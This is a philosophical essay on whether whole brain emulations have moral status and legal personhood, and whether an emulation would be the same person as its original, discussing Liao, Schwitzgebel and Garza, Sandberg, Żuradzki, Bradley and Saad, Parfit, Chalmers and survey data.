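In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2010) argues that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, which nearly all humans have from the start. The relevant genes must be active and working together, but the being need not be a moral agent, have the potential to become one, or belong to a particular kind. Liao also allows that a machine could qualify if it had something that did the same job as the genes, so his account could cover emulations even though it is framed in terms of genes.

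Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, objects that Liao's account makes too much depend on a small physical difference. He imagines parents whose daughter Betsy is conscious but will never be a moral agent. The doctors first say that her illness has stopped the relevant genes from having their normal effect, which would mean that she has the genetic basis for moral agency and so, on Liao's account, has rights. They then discover that the test results were mixed up and that Betsy is missing one of those genes. Liao's condition therefore does not cover her, although nothing about how she thinks or feels has changed.

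Grau also imagines a lawnmower whose hardware and software amount to the basis for moral agency, but which is too damaged ever to think or feel. On Liao's account it would have rights, and its interests would outweigh those of a whale. A laboratory could easily produce something similar. A scan of Ines might preserve the circuits that normally support moral agency but have faults elsewhere that stop it from ever experiencing anything. It is hard to see why anyone should save that program before a whale. Grau concludes that the basis for moral agency is valuable only because of what it normally leads to. In *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, Liao (2012) replies that Grau's objections don't undermine his own account, and criticises Grau's preferred alternative, which gives all humans rights because of their species.

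McKeown holds that having a mind gives a being moral status, so his view is not a fourth rival on which only embodied agents have it. But he argues that the body helps determine what we owe a being, because its physical form affects what it can choose, and so what it comes to value. For example, chaining a prisoner to a wall is wrong partly because the prisoner has arms and legs and wants to use them.

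This helps us think about Ines's emulation, because her needs would differ from ours in some ways. Stopping her computer overnight might not bother her, although stopping a human body overnight would kill it. Keeping her in one simulated room for a year could be as cruel as confining a human to a real one. Anyone who goes further than McKeown and says that a being has no moral status unless it can act through a body would have to explain why a completely paralysed person has it.

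The table shows how these accounts apply to four models, assuming that both emulations have the experiences functionalists would expect. The third model is an early version of Ines's emulation that can feel pain and warmth but has no concept of itself and makes no plans.

| Model | Is it sentient? | Which of Warren's traits? | Does its kind typically have the capacities? | Does it have Liao's physical basis? | What would its body affect, for McKeown? |
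|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hand | No | None | No | No | Nothing, because it has no mind |
| Behavioural model | No good evidence that it is | Communication, perhaps some reasoning | Probably not | Probably not | Nothing, unless it has a mind |
| Sentient emulation without self-awareness | Yes | Consciousness, perhaps little else | Depends on which kind we choose | Yes, if the right circuits are active together | How to keep it comfortable |
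| Full emulation | Yes | All five | Not by descent, but yes among working emulations | Yes | What freedom, company and activity it needs |

The accounts disagree most about the third model, and a laboratory would probably create something like it long before a full emulation. If sentience is enough for full moral status, the laboratory has made a person and may not use her in painful tests. If Warren's list is right, the laboratory has probably made something closer to a rabbit than to a person. On Liao's account, the answer would depend on which circuits survived the scan.

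### The no-relevant-difference argument

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, try to defend the rights of artificial minds without first choosing among these accounts. Their argument has two premises:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another doesn't, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains why.
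2. There could be artificial intelligences that don't differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. So there could be artificial intelligences that deserve the same moral consideration as human beings.

The first premise is familiar from arguments against racism. Anyone who wants to treat two people unequally has to point to a difference that justifies it, and skin colour is not one. Rejecting the premise would make moral status arbitrary, so most opponents dispute the second.

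To defend it, Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. Psychological properties include conscious experience and abilities such as reasoning, and social properties include relationships such as being someone's child or a citizen of a country. A being's material and construction can matter a great deal, but only through their effects on its psychology and relationships. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that all the well-known modern secular theories of moral status fit this restriction, whether they emphasise reason, pleasure and pain, or relationships.

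The conclusion is only that some possible artificial being would deserve equal treatment, which leaves open whether an emulation on an ordinary computer would be such a being. Searle could accept the whole argument and add that Ines's emulation differs from her in the most relevant way, because it has no experiences. So the argument can't settle disputes about consciousness. It does imply that if the emulation has the same mental life as Ines, anyone who still wants to give the emulation a lower status needs to name some other difference.

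### Origin, copies and bodies

Some people think an emulation's moral status depends on how it began. In *Personhood in the Intelligence Age*, Mostaque (2026) argues that personhood is "a standing, not a score". Newborn babies have it without earning it and dying people keep it, so it can't depend on how much a being can do or feel. Mostaque concludes that it depends on the kind of beginning a being had and on whether the being belongs to the line that a community protects as its own.

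This explains the baby's status well, but it doesn't show that an emulation lacks it. Being born to human parents might be only one way to become a person, just as people can become citizens by birth or by naturalisation. It is also unclear whether Ines's emulation is outside the line, since the laboratory copied her from a member of the community and she remembers growing up there.

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom takes the opposite position, that a being's moral status doesn't depend on how it came to exist, even if somebody designed it deliberately. Schwitzgebel and Garza support a similar view with an imaginary society in which engineers built some members from raw materials as infants. These people grow up, work and marry like everyone else, and neither they nor their friends know that they were built. If a medical test revealed this, it would be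 cruel to take away their rights.

Someone who thinks origin matters could answer that learning where something came from sometimes rightly changes how we value it. A painting loses most of its value when an expert shows it is a perfect forgery. But a painting is valuable to the people who look at it, and they may care who painted it. A neighbour's moral status is supposed to protect her for her own sake, and nothing about her life has changed except that other people have read a test result.

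People also use origin to argue that a creator may do as he likes with his creation. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a fully human mind that costs its owner $10 a month to run. After a couple of years the owner would rather spend the money on a magazine, and when the robot complains, he tells it to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him with a couple who have a child, raise him happily for eight years, and then painlessly kill him because they want to buy a boat. The couple would never have had the child if they had expected to pay for him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse killing him. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that making someone creates extra duties, much like a parent's. If the laboratory can adjust how cheerful the emulation is or what she sees when she opens a simulated door, it is also responsible for much of what happens to her.

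Another possible reason to give an emulation less moral status than a human is that a laboratory could restore her from a backup, whereas a human life is fragile and unique. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that someone could make an artificial person whom nobody can copy. That is enough to save their argument, but it doesn't help an emulation who does have a backup. If the laboratory saved her last night and deletes her today, she may lose only a day, depending on whether the restored emulation is the same person. That could make deleting her less serious, but a backup wouldn't make a day of torture hurt any less. Death can also be worse for a being that would otherwise live longer. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a woman of eighty who has ten years left with an artificial twin who has a thousand, and suggest that the twin's destruction might be the greater tragedy.

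The lack of a human body is the weakest of the proposed reasons to deny an emulation moral status. Nobody loses moral status by getting an artificial arm, and the same should be true of an artificial brain part that contributes to the person's mind exactly as the old part did. An emulation without any body might become lonely or frightened, or lose interest in food and sleep. These differences affect what would be good for her, and McKeown would want the laboratory to take them seriously, but they are not reasons to care less about her.

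So if the emulation has Ines's mental life, none of these three differences justifies giving her a lower status. The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat her worse, and someone might still find another difference that does justify it. In practice, though, the most important doubt will be whether she has that mental life.

### Assuming the emulation can feel

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain. He proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse should get the care that a real mouse would get in the same experiment. He told Gizmodo that it might be best to make this assumption about "any emulated system". Applied to Ines, the rule would require the laboratory to treat her emulation as it would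 treat her.

We can use the rule without first solving the problem of consciousness, because every emulation has an original and we already have some idea of how to treat mice and people. The rule also doesn't depend on how the emulation looks. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe ASIMO, a small humanoid robot that danced and joked on stage at Disneyland and was so cute that Schwitzgebel would have been reluctant to shoot it. An emulation of Ines with no face or voice might arouse much less sympathy, even if she could suffer and the robot couldn't.

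Sandberg's rule has a gap because a faulty emulation could be worse off than its original ever was. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that we would have a duty to look after. If Ines has never had a seizure or a hallucination, a laboratory that assumes her emulation has the same mental properties could overlook both in the emulation. The laboratory should therefore treat the original's mental life as a starting point and look for signs that the emulation is worse off.

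A cautious rule could also prevent the research that makes emulations worth building. The legal scholar Henry Greely raised this problem in a 2021 article about living stand-ins for human brains. *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (Żuradzki, 2021) lists the four types he discussed: animals with edited genes, animals with some human brain cells, small pieces of human neural tissue grown in a laboratory, and living human brain tissue kept outside the body. Scientists want these stand-ins because they can't ethically do many experiments on human brains. But a stand-in is most useful when it closely resembles a human brain, and if it resembles one closely enough, the same ethical limits may apply to it.

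Greely's dilemma applies directly to whole brain emulation, although he wasn't writing about software. Suppose researchers want to study how chronic pain changes a person over twenty years. They couldn't learn this from a simulated hand. They might learn it from an emulation of Ines, but under Sandberg's rule they would have to treat twenty years of simulated pain like twenty years of pain inflicted on Ines. The dilemma is less severe for research that needs only part of a brain. Someone who wants to know how a drug changes the firing of a few thousand neurons can emulate those neurons alone, with much less risk of creating anyone who suffers.

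### When caution becomes a mistake

Żuradzki thinks that many people who write about brain surrogates, including Greely, have worried about under-attribution (failing to recognise a being's moral status) but not over-attribution (recognising moral status that a being lacks). He considers a regulator who must either allow or ban some research. If the regulator allows it and the surrogates have high moral status, they suffer serious harm. If the regulator bans it and the surrogates lack that status, people lose the benefits of the research even though no surrogate was at risk. Żuradzki asks opponents of the research to explain why they treat under-attribution as much more important, especially when it is very unlikely.

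Suppose a laboratory could use an emulation to test a new treatment for epilepsy. The test would cause the emulation 1,000 days of severe suffering if it is conscious, and would harm nobody if it isn't. Either way, the treatment would spare human patients 50 days of equally severe suffering.

If the emulation is conscious, allowing the test causes 1,000 days of suffering to prevent 50, so allowing it by mistake costs 950 days. If the emulation isn't conscious, banning the test by mistake costs the patients 50 days. Let p be the chance that the emulation is conscious. To minimise expected suffering, the regulator should ban the test when

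p × 950 > (1 − p) × 50

which is the case whenever p is more than 5%.

| Chance that the emulation is conscious | Expected cost of wrongly allowing the test | Expected cost of wrongly banning it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 950 = 9.5 days | 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 days | Allow |
| 5% | 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 days | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 days | Equal |
| 10% | 0.10 × 950 = 95 days | 0.90 × 50 = 45 days | Ban |

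A regulator who applied Sandberg's rule strictly would act as though the emulation were conscious and ban the test in every row. On these numbers, the ban would be a mistake at a 1% chance of consciousness, because the test would cause an expected 10 days of suffering and spare patients 50. At 10%, the ban would be right, and a regulator who ignored the emulation because it was probably unconscious would do more harm than good.

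Nobody can measure p. Someone who finds the replacement argument convincing might say 80%, and someone who agrees with Seth might say 2%. Żuradzki adds that the uncertainty is moral as well as factual. Two regulators could agree about everything that happens inside the emulation and still disagree about whether sentience without self-awareness gives it full moral status. p has to reflect both kinds of uncertainty, and small changes in it can reverse the decision.

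The calculation is also open to a moral objection. It adds up suffering as if it didn't matter who suffers or why, but full moral status is supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed for others. Hardly anyone would allow doctors to torture one patient for 50 days without her consent to spare others 1,000 days of illness. If the emulation might be a person, the harm of wrongly allowing the test should therefore be set much higher than 950. Raising it to 100,000 would justify a ban whenever p was more than about 0.05%. But even someone who accepts this objection has to ignore some risks. We let people drive to work although every journey has a tiny chance of killing someone, and a regulator who banned every program with the slightest chance of being a person would have to ban nearly all software.

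The regulator may have options besides allowing the test as it stands and banning it. In a commentary on the same article by Greely, Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning recommend measures proportionate to the risk. If the laboratory can block the signals that would carry most of the pain without spoiling the test, the possible suffering might fall from 1,000 days to 100. The test would then be worth allowing unless the chance of consciousness was more than 50%. Blocking the pain may barely reduce the benefit to patients, so it makes sense even if the chance of consciousness is only 1%, which is too low to justify a complete ban.

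Sandberg's rule, that we should assume an emulation can feel what its original feels, is more convincing as a guide to which harms to look for and which precautions are worth taking. It is a poor reason to ignore the burdens those precautions place on other people. If someone can rescue either Ines, a real woman who is drowning, or a computer running an emulation that may not feel anything, treating the two as certainly equal could lead them to let Ines drown.

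### Who controls the computer

Even a laboratory that accepts all this would have extraordinary power over the emulation. It could copy her, change her memories or stop her with a single command. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) is about this dependence. It uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which someone is vulnerable to you if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from you, and you are free to withhold it. An emulation that runs on one company's computers meets all three conditions for nearly everything in its life. A small child is similarly dependent but grows up, while Ines's emulation could remain dependent for as long as she exists.

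Chomanski asks whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable. In one of his examples, a genie offers to turn a man called Balthasar's frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The genie will also put a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar change the child's moods and personality or kill the child at any time. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, because nobody will ever misuse the device, but must refuse in a world of sadists. The child is equally vulnerable in both worlds, so the answer depends on how other people are likely to behave, and real people are somewhere in between.

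He concludes that protecting emulations depends mainly on designing good institutions. He argues that a competitive system with several centres of power is more likely to protect them than a single central authority. This fits his account of vulnerability, in which emulations are less vulnerable when there are more independent providers. If ten companies could run Ines's emulation and she could move freely between them, no single company could threaten her with deletion.

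But an emulation can't "move freely" unless the company running her cooperates. It could refuse to transfer her, or transfer her and secretly keep a copy that she might never find out about. Competition could also make things worse if the companies were paid by people who wanted cheap labour from emulations, rather than by the emulations themselves. So a competitive system would still need some authority to enforce her right to leave and to inspect the computers she had left. If a single authority ran the whole system, though, an emulation it mistreated would have nobody else to turn to.

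### The case of Emma

Institutions would have to protect emulations while a laboratory was still developing them. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with a story set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind tries to emulate a human brain. OpenMind hopes to use emulations as a new form of artificial intelligence, because governments have banned AI systems more advanced than the leading model of 2030. Its first human emulation, Emma, is a composite of brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and many of her settings are averages of theirs.

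At first Emma is so incoherent that she can hardly be said to believe or want anything. OpenMind adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, until her states resemble dreaming or psychosis. By then she plausibly has emotions and conscious thoughts, but they don't fit together. After the equivalent of roughly another million years, she can think clearly. She then scores so highly on intelligence tests that safety rules require OpenMind to test her in a secure virtual environment.

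Developers align an AI system when they shape its goals to fit human values. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of doing this could seriously wrong someone like Emma. In their story she is confined and watched, and her goals are modified. They also discuss deception, suffering and destruction. Most of these things would be terrible to do to an innocent woman, even if a company might reasonably do them to a program that feels nothing. Leaving her goals alone isn't clearly better, because a powerful emulation with the wrong goals could be dangerous to everyone else. They conclude that developers should have a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings, and should delay until they have dealt with the ethical problems. They don't claim that aligning an emulation ethically is impossible.

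Emma's case is difficult for most accounts of moral status. Her worst period may be the millions of years when she can suffer but can't reason, communicate or think of herself as anyone in particular. On Warren's list she might not yet be a person during that time, and a company that waited until she became one to protect her would act after most of the harm was done. Sandberg's rule doesn't fit her well either. She has no single original, and treating her like an average volunteer would ignore her million years in something like psychosis, which no volunteer has experienced.

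The numbers in the story are fictional, and an emulation built from a single good scan might need far less adjustment. Still, there is no guarantee that Ines's emulation would wake up feeling well. Bradley and Saad's case is a good reason to stop and examine an emulation between attempts, and to ask whether it is suffering long before it can hold a conversation.

### Could the law recognise an emulation?

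As the example of ships showed, something can be a legal person without having moral status. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that, under the dominant theory of legal personhood, a legal person is something with legal rights or duties, and almost anything can be one. The law can also protect a being without making it a person, as when it punishes cruelty to dogs.

In 2011 the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard proposed a test for an artificial being that asks to be treated as a person instead of as property. It should have a right to personhood if it has three capacities:

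1. It can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication.
2. It has a sense of itself and cares about carrying out its plans for its life.
3. It can live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

A full emulation of Ines should easily pass Hubbard's test if she has Ines's mind. The emulation without self-awareness would fail the test's second condition even if it were in agony, so the test can't be the only legal protection. It works better for deciding who should own herself than for deciding whom we may hurt.

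Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Under an Idaho law that began as a 2022 bill, artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2024 Utah passed a law that stops government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals and parts of nature. North Dakota's legislature also considered a ban, but reduced the bill to a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws.

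None of this wording mentions brain emulations, so a court would have to decide whether Ines's emulation is an artificial intelligence. The state could say that she is a computer program that thinks, which is what most people mean by "artificial intelligence". Her lawyer could reply that nobody designed her intelligence and it is human intelligence running on a machine. Kamil Muzyka's 2013 outline of personhood law makes a similar distinction in its title, which lists artificial intelligences and "emulated human entities" separately. If the lawyer won that point, the state could still argue that the computer is an inanimate object.

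The lawmakers' intentions would probably count against her. Liebman reports that the sponsor of Utah's bill said it identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it". If a judge took this as a guide, the lawyer would have to show that the emulation is a human being, which is difficult given the term's biological meaning. The lawyer might do better to argue that the legislators were thinking about chatbots, rivers and orangutans and had never considered a copied human mind.

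Both states still allow corporations to be legal persons. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho's ban on personhood for AI conflicts with this, because an AI system could operate a corporation. An emulation who ran a company might use the company's legal powers to sign contracts and own property, perhaps including the computer she runs on, but those rights would belong to the company. If someone deleted her, the company could sue for the damage to its property, but the law might not recognize any wrong done to her.

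## Whether an emulation is the same person as the original

If a court did recognise Ines's emulation as a person, it would soon have to decide whether she is Ines or a new person with Ines's memories. She could have full moral status either way. She remembers buying Ines's flat and marrying Ines's husband, and she wants to go home. The flat is hers if she is Ines, but not if she is a new person, because her life would then have begun in the laboratory and she would never have bought it.

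Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains why a matching mind doesn't settle this. He imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule and so, by his own principle, has the same kinds of experience. But either could die while the other lived on. They are exactly alike (qualitatively identical) without being one and the same thing (numerically identical). So copying Ines's organisation isn't enough to make the emulation Ines, even if it is enough to make the emulation conscious.

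### Four accounts of survival

Most philosophers think that a person lasts through time because of some kind of continuity, but they disagree about which kind. Philosophers in the tradition that began with Locke think it is psychological. Derek Parfit described it as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Ines at sixty may have forgotten her first day at school, but she remembers being thirty, and at thirty she remembered that day. Olson understands why this account appeals to people who hope to upload themselves. The emulation's mental properties would resemble Ines's and be caused by them, much as her mental properties today resemble yesterday's and were caused by them.

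Olson thinks that Ines is a living organism, a view philosophers call animalism. As Gottlieb puts it in *Persistence Without Personhood* (2021), animalists think we are persons only in the way that some of us are nurses or New Yorkers. On this view, an emulation can't be Ines because it isn't an organism. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), Olson questions whether merely transferring information could literally move a human being to a computer, since sending a building's plans to another city doesn't move the building.

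Under Robert Nozick's proposal, Ines continues as whoever is most closely related to her at the later time, if the relation is close enough. Michael Cerullo defends branching identity, on which one person can continue along several branches at once. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) adds that on this view each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending a branch would be a death.

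| What the laboratory does | Psychological continuity | Living organism | Closest continuer | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys her brain and runs one emulation | The emulation is Ines, if a scan is the right kind of cause | Ines is dead | The emulation is Ines, if it is close enough | The emulation continues Ines |
| Leaves her unharmed and runs one emulation | Both are continuous with her, so a further rule must decide | Only the woman who walks out is Ines | Only the woman who walks out is Ines | Both continue Ines |
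| Destroys her brain and runs two emulations | Both are continuous with her, but for Parfit neither is identical to her | Ines is dead | Neither is Ines, because they tie | Both continue Ines |
| Destroys her brain and loses a tenth of her memories | The emulation is probably Ines | Ines is dead | The emulation is probably Ines | The emulation probably continues Ines |

The missing tenth of her memories matters least, because Parfit required only that a person keep at least half the usual number of psychological connections from one day to the next, and memories are only some of those connections. Which tenth was missing would matter more. If Ines lost every memory of her children, she might still count as the same person on all three psychological accounts, but her children would have good reason to grieve.

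The closest-continuer account gives sensible answers in all four cases, but it makes Ines's survival depend on what happens to other people. Suppose the emulation wakes in a locked room and wonders whether she is Ines. She can't find out by examining herself, because the answer depends on whether a technician next door left the original alive. If the technician starts a second emulation at the same moment, neither is Ines, even though nothing in the first room has changed. Chalmers notes that some will find this unacceptable.

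### When there are two of her

Suppose the laboratory destroys Ines's brain and runs two emulations, A and B, in separate simulated cities. If A is Ines and B is Ines, then

A = Ines and Ines = B, so A = B

But A spends the summer learning the piano and B doesn't. One person can't know and not know how to play the piano at the same time, so A and B are two people, and at most one of them is Ines. Neither has a better claim than the other to being Ines. The same reasoning applies if the scan leaves Ines unharmed, since she and her emulation will also begin to differ.

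Branching identity avoids the contradiction by using a relation that one person can have to several others. A and B can both continue Ines without being each other, just as two sisters can have the same mother. An article from Carboncopies defends this view for someone who stays awake during a harmless scan. It disputes the usual assumption that her stream of consciousness carries on in her own head while an unrelated stream starts in the computer. But a relation that one person can have to two others isn't identity in the ordinary sense, so its defenders still have to explain why Ines should care about it as she cares about her own future.

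Another proposal is that Ines is like a novel, which can have many copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way, and that the leading theories of personal identity rule uploading out because they treat minds as concrete things. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also permits branching by distinguishing a type from its tokens, roughly as a novel is distinct from its copies. This lets us say that A and B are both Ines. But burning one paperback does no harm to the novel, whereas A would surely regard her own deletion as a disaster even if B lived on happily in the other city.

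Parfit accepted that Ines is neither A nor B but denied that this is bad for her. His main example is an operation that transplants each half of a patient's brain into a different body, where both halves work. If only one transplant had succeeded, a believer in psychological continuity would say that the patient had survived. It would be strange if the success of the other transplant killed her. Parfit replied to those who think that dividing is like dying that "two does not equal zero" (quoted in Kent). He concluded that the patient's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though she is not identical to either.

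Parfit's view narrows the disagreement with animalists. In an earlier book quoted by Gottlieb, Olson says that our practical concern for our own future is closely connected with psychological continuity and need not follow identity. In his 2022 essay, Olson also asks whether uploading might be just as good for us even if it couldn't move us to a computer. An animalist could therefore tell Ines that she will not be in the computer but still has reason to care about what happens there.

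*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people who hope to upload themselves must either revise the ordinary idea of identity and explain why survival in the revised sense is worth wanting, or keep the ordinary idea and explain why uploading would achieve survival in the ordinary sense. Parfit took the first option. His brain-division example is a serious attempt at the explanation, but it persuades only those who already agree that the patient would survive a single transplant because of her psychology.

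If psychological connection is what matters, survival can also come in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious artificial person who dies in a parachuting accident in August. A week later, a new Shriya wakes from a backup made in March. She has lost five months and will need to retake her knitting course, which seems much less serious than dying. The loss would have been far greater if her last backup had been made ten years before the accident. If it had been made when she was five, the accident would have been much more like death, because the restored child would probably grow into a very different person.

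Contract disputes and criminal trials usually require a yes or no answer about whether someone is the same person, which is awkward if survival comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel thinks the new Shriya should perhaps give the lectures the old one promised in July if she comes from a five-month-old backup, but presumably not if she is a child. Responsibility for a crime committed in July is harder to decide. If someone had started the March backup in a second body straight away, the second Shriya clearly wouldn't be guilty of what the first did in July. The actual case differs only in that the backup started later, and it is hard to see how that delay could make her guilty.

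### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers gives an argument that uploading would kill Ines and an argument that she would survive it. The pessimistic one starts from the harmless scan:

1. If the scan leaves Ines unharmed, the emulation is not Ines.
2. If the emulation is not Ines when the scan leaves her unharmed, it is not Ines when the scan destroys her.
3. So if the scan destroys her, the emulation is not Ines.

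The first premise is natural to accept because the woman who walks out of the laboratory still has Ines's flat, husband and friends, and the emulation seems to be a copy. The second premise is that destroying the original can't turn a copy into Ines.

The optimistic argument starts from the gradual replacement that Chalmers also uses to argue about consciousness:

1. Ines survives if surgeons replace her brain with equivalent silicon circuits, 1% a month for 100 months.
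2. If she survives gradual replacement, she survives having her whole brain replaced at once.
3. So she survives instant destructive uploading.

To support the first premise, let Inesₙ be the patient after n months. If replacing 1% of a brain never produces a different person, then

Inesₙ₊₁ = Inesₙ for every n from 0 to 99, so Ines₁₀₀ = Ines₀

Someone could object that each operation preserves most of Ines but not all of her. If each preserved 99% of what matters and the losses compounded, only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would be left after 100 operations. But Chalmers points out that our brains replace their own matter over the years, and few of us think this is slowly killing us. If surgeons keep Ines awake throughout, she also has an unbroken stream of consciousness, which he considers an extremely strong reason to say she has survived.

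Gottlieb would accept the stream of consciousness as only part of the reason. He imagines a man, John, whose stream of consciousness continues into an afterlife where he has no beliefs, intentions or memories and can't form any. Gottlieb argues that even if this is still John, he has lost what makes it rational for him to look forward to his future or for others to blame him for his past. The patient in Chalmers's example keeps her memories and plans as well as her stream, so she has a much better claim than John to have survived.

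The conclusions of Chalmers's two arguments can't both be true. He thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the harmless scan as division. On that view, Ines survives as both the woman and the emulation, even if she isn't strictly identical to both, so the pessimist's first premise is false as a claim about survival. An optimist who prefers Nozick's account can instead reject the second premise, because destroying the original removes the emulation's rival.

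Chalmers recommends that pessimists about uploading accept gradual uploading as survival but deny that instant uploading is just as good, on the grounds that the partly replaced brains in between preserve the person. Weber defends this position in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* against Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who argue that speed can't matter. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain would take about 1,000 days. A faster machine could do it in a day or a second, and Wiley and Koene think it would be arbitrary to pick a speed above which the patient dies.

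Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car is still your car after years of replacement parts, but if a garage threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, you would have a new car. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. After each small repair, most of the car is there because it was there the day before, but almost none of it is after the overnight rebuild. In the same way, gradual replacement lets Ines's brain keep causing its own next state, while scanning and copying breaks that process.

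This shows that preferring gradual uploading isn't arbitrary, and a boundary can be real without being sharp. But a scan also passes on the effects of Ines's brain, through a file instead of living tissue. Someone who thinks psychology is what matters can ask why the route should make a difference if Ines's memories and intentions are preserved. Weber's examples are about cars, trees and statues, which have no memories or intentions to pass on. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, and he is reasonably confident only about gradual uploading.

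### What a wiring diagram would leave out

These arguments assume a perfect emulation. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks what would survive if the laboratory copied only Ines's connectome. A connectome leaves out hormones and other chemicals that alter how neurons behave. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, such chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. In nervous systems generally, they can switch a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome.

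Mandelbaum infers that a copy made from the connectome alone could lack traits that people regard as central to who they are. If Ines is restless and full of ideas, her copy might be listless. Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that nearly everyone who writes about emulation already expects to need more than the connectome. Most of the experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom polled did expect this, and the reply is a good defence of emulation in general. But Mandelbaum's point still applies to anyone who proposes to preserve a person by preserving her connectome alone.

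People also change a great deal without becoming someone else. An illness could make Ines listless for years, and nobody would say that she had died. But she would still have the same body and brain, which is a reason to count her as Ines that doesn't depend on her character. An emulation is connected to her only by her psychology, so a large change in character would do more to weaken its claim to be Ines.

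Mandelbaum's other doubt applies to more detailed emulations too. If consciousness depends on the brain's biology, the emulation would feel nothing, and he suspects that desires require feeling. Many theories hold that a system without desires can't have beliefs either. An emulation with neither would fail even the psychological test of identity, because it would lack the mental states that are supposed to continue Ines's. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true, and a functionalist who thinks the emulation is conscious gets no further reason from this doubt to deny that it is Ines.

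### Could a behavioural model continue a life?

On a psychological account, the program trained on Ines's letters would continue her life only if it had memories and intentions of its own that came from hers. It is causally linked to her, since her memories caused her letters and the letters shaped the program. But a diary has the same kind of link to its writer, and nobody thinks it continues her life, because it represents her memories without having any. The program's accurate answers are poor evidence that it has memories or intentions of its own.

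Even if a mindclone had a mind, there would be reason to doubt that it was Ines. Her letters leave out most of what she remembers, and she could have written the same letters after many different childhoods. The program could leave the gaps empty or fill them with plausible inventions. It might get the colour of her childhood bedroom right, but only by guessing. An emulation missing a tenth of her memories would still have the other nine-tenths, because the scanner copied them.

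Chalmers discusses a more ambitious possibility called reconstructive uploading. A far more capable AI system might use writings, recordings, genetic material, brain scans and other people's testimony to rebuild something close to a functional copy of a dead person's brain. An optimist could compare a reconstructed Einstein to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that only a copy had survived. Chalmers thinks people's views on this will probably match their views on ordinary scanning. That seems right if the records include detailed brain scans, but a system with only letters would have to infer most of the brain from information about other people's brains.

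Ines's family might decide that the program is Ines. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) connects mind uploading with the social construction of identity. Kent's analogy with fatherhood suggests how far such a decision could settle the question. Before anyone knew about genes, people in some societies could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as him. The discovery of DNA revealed a genetic link as well, and many people decided that it mattered, though others still think parenthood is mainly a role. Ines's family could likewise treat the program as Ines for years and then change their minds when they learned how it worked.

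### What philosophers and practitioners think

Surveys have asked philosophers whether a person would survive a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. According to Chalmers, 38% of the 931 philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31% towards death. The split between survival and death was 67% to 22% among those who favoured a psychological account of identity, and 12% to 70% among those who favoured a biological account. In a later survey, which McKenzie and colleagues cite, 35.2% chose survival and 40.1% chose death.

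McKenzie and colleagues asked people who worked in biostasis about emulation. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually by cold or chemical fixation, in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited 46 people and received 22 replies. They asked about "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself" and told respondents to imagine that it was done optimally. Anyone who would never want biostasis could answer as a particular person who had signed up for it.

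| Would it be revival and allow continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards revival. This is weak evidence of what experts generally think, because the researchers recruited through their own networks and a conference, and several of the researchers work for organisations that preserve people. In an earlier survey of people interested in cryonics (preservation by freezing), only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. The newer survey's wording also combines two questions. A follower of Parfit might count the emulation as revival in every way that matters and still be unsure what "continuity of experience" adds.

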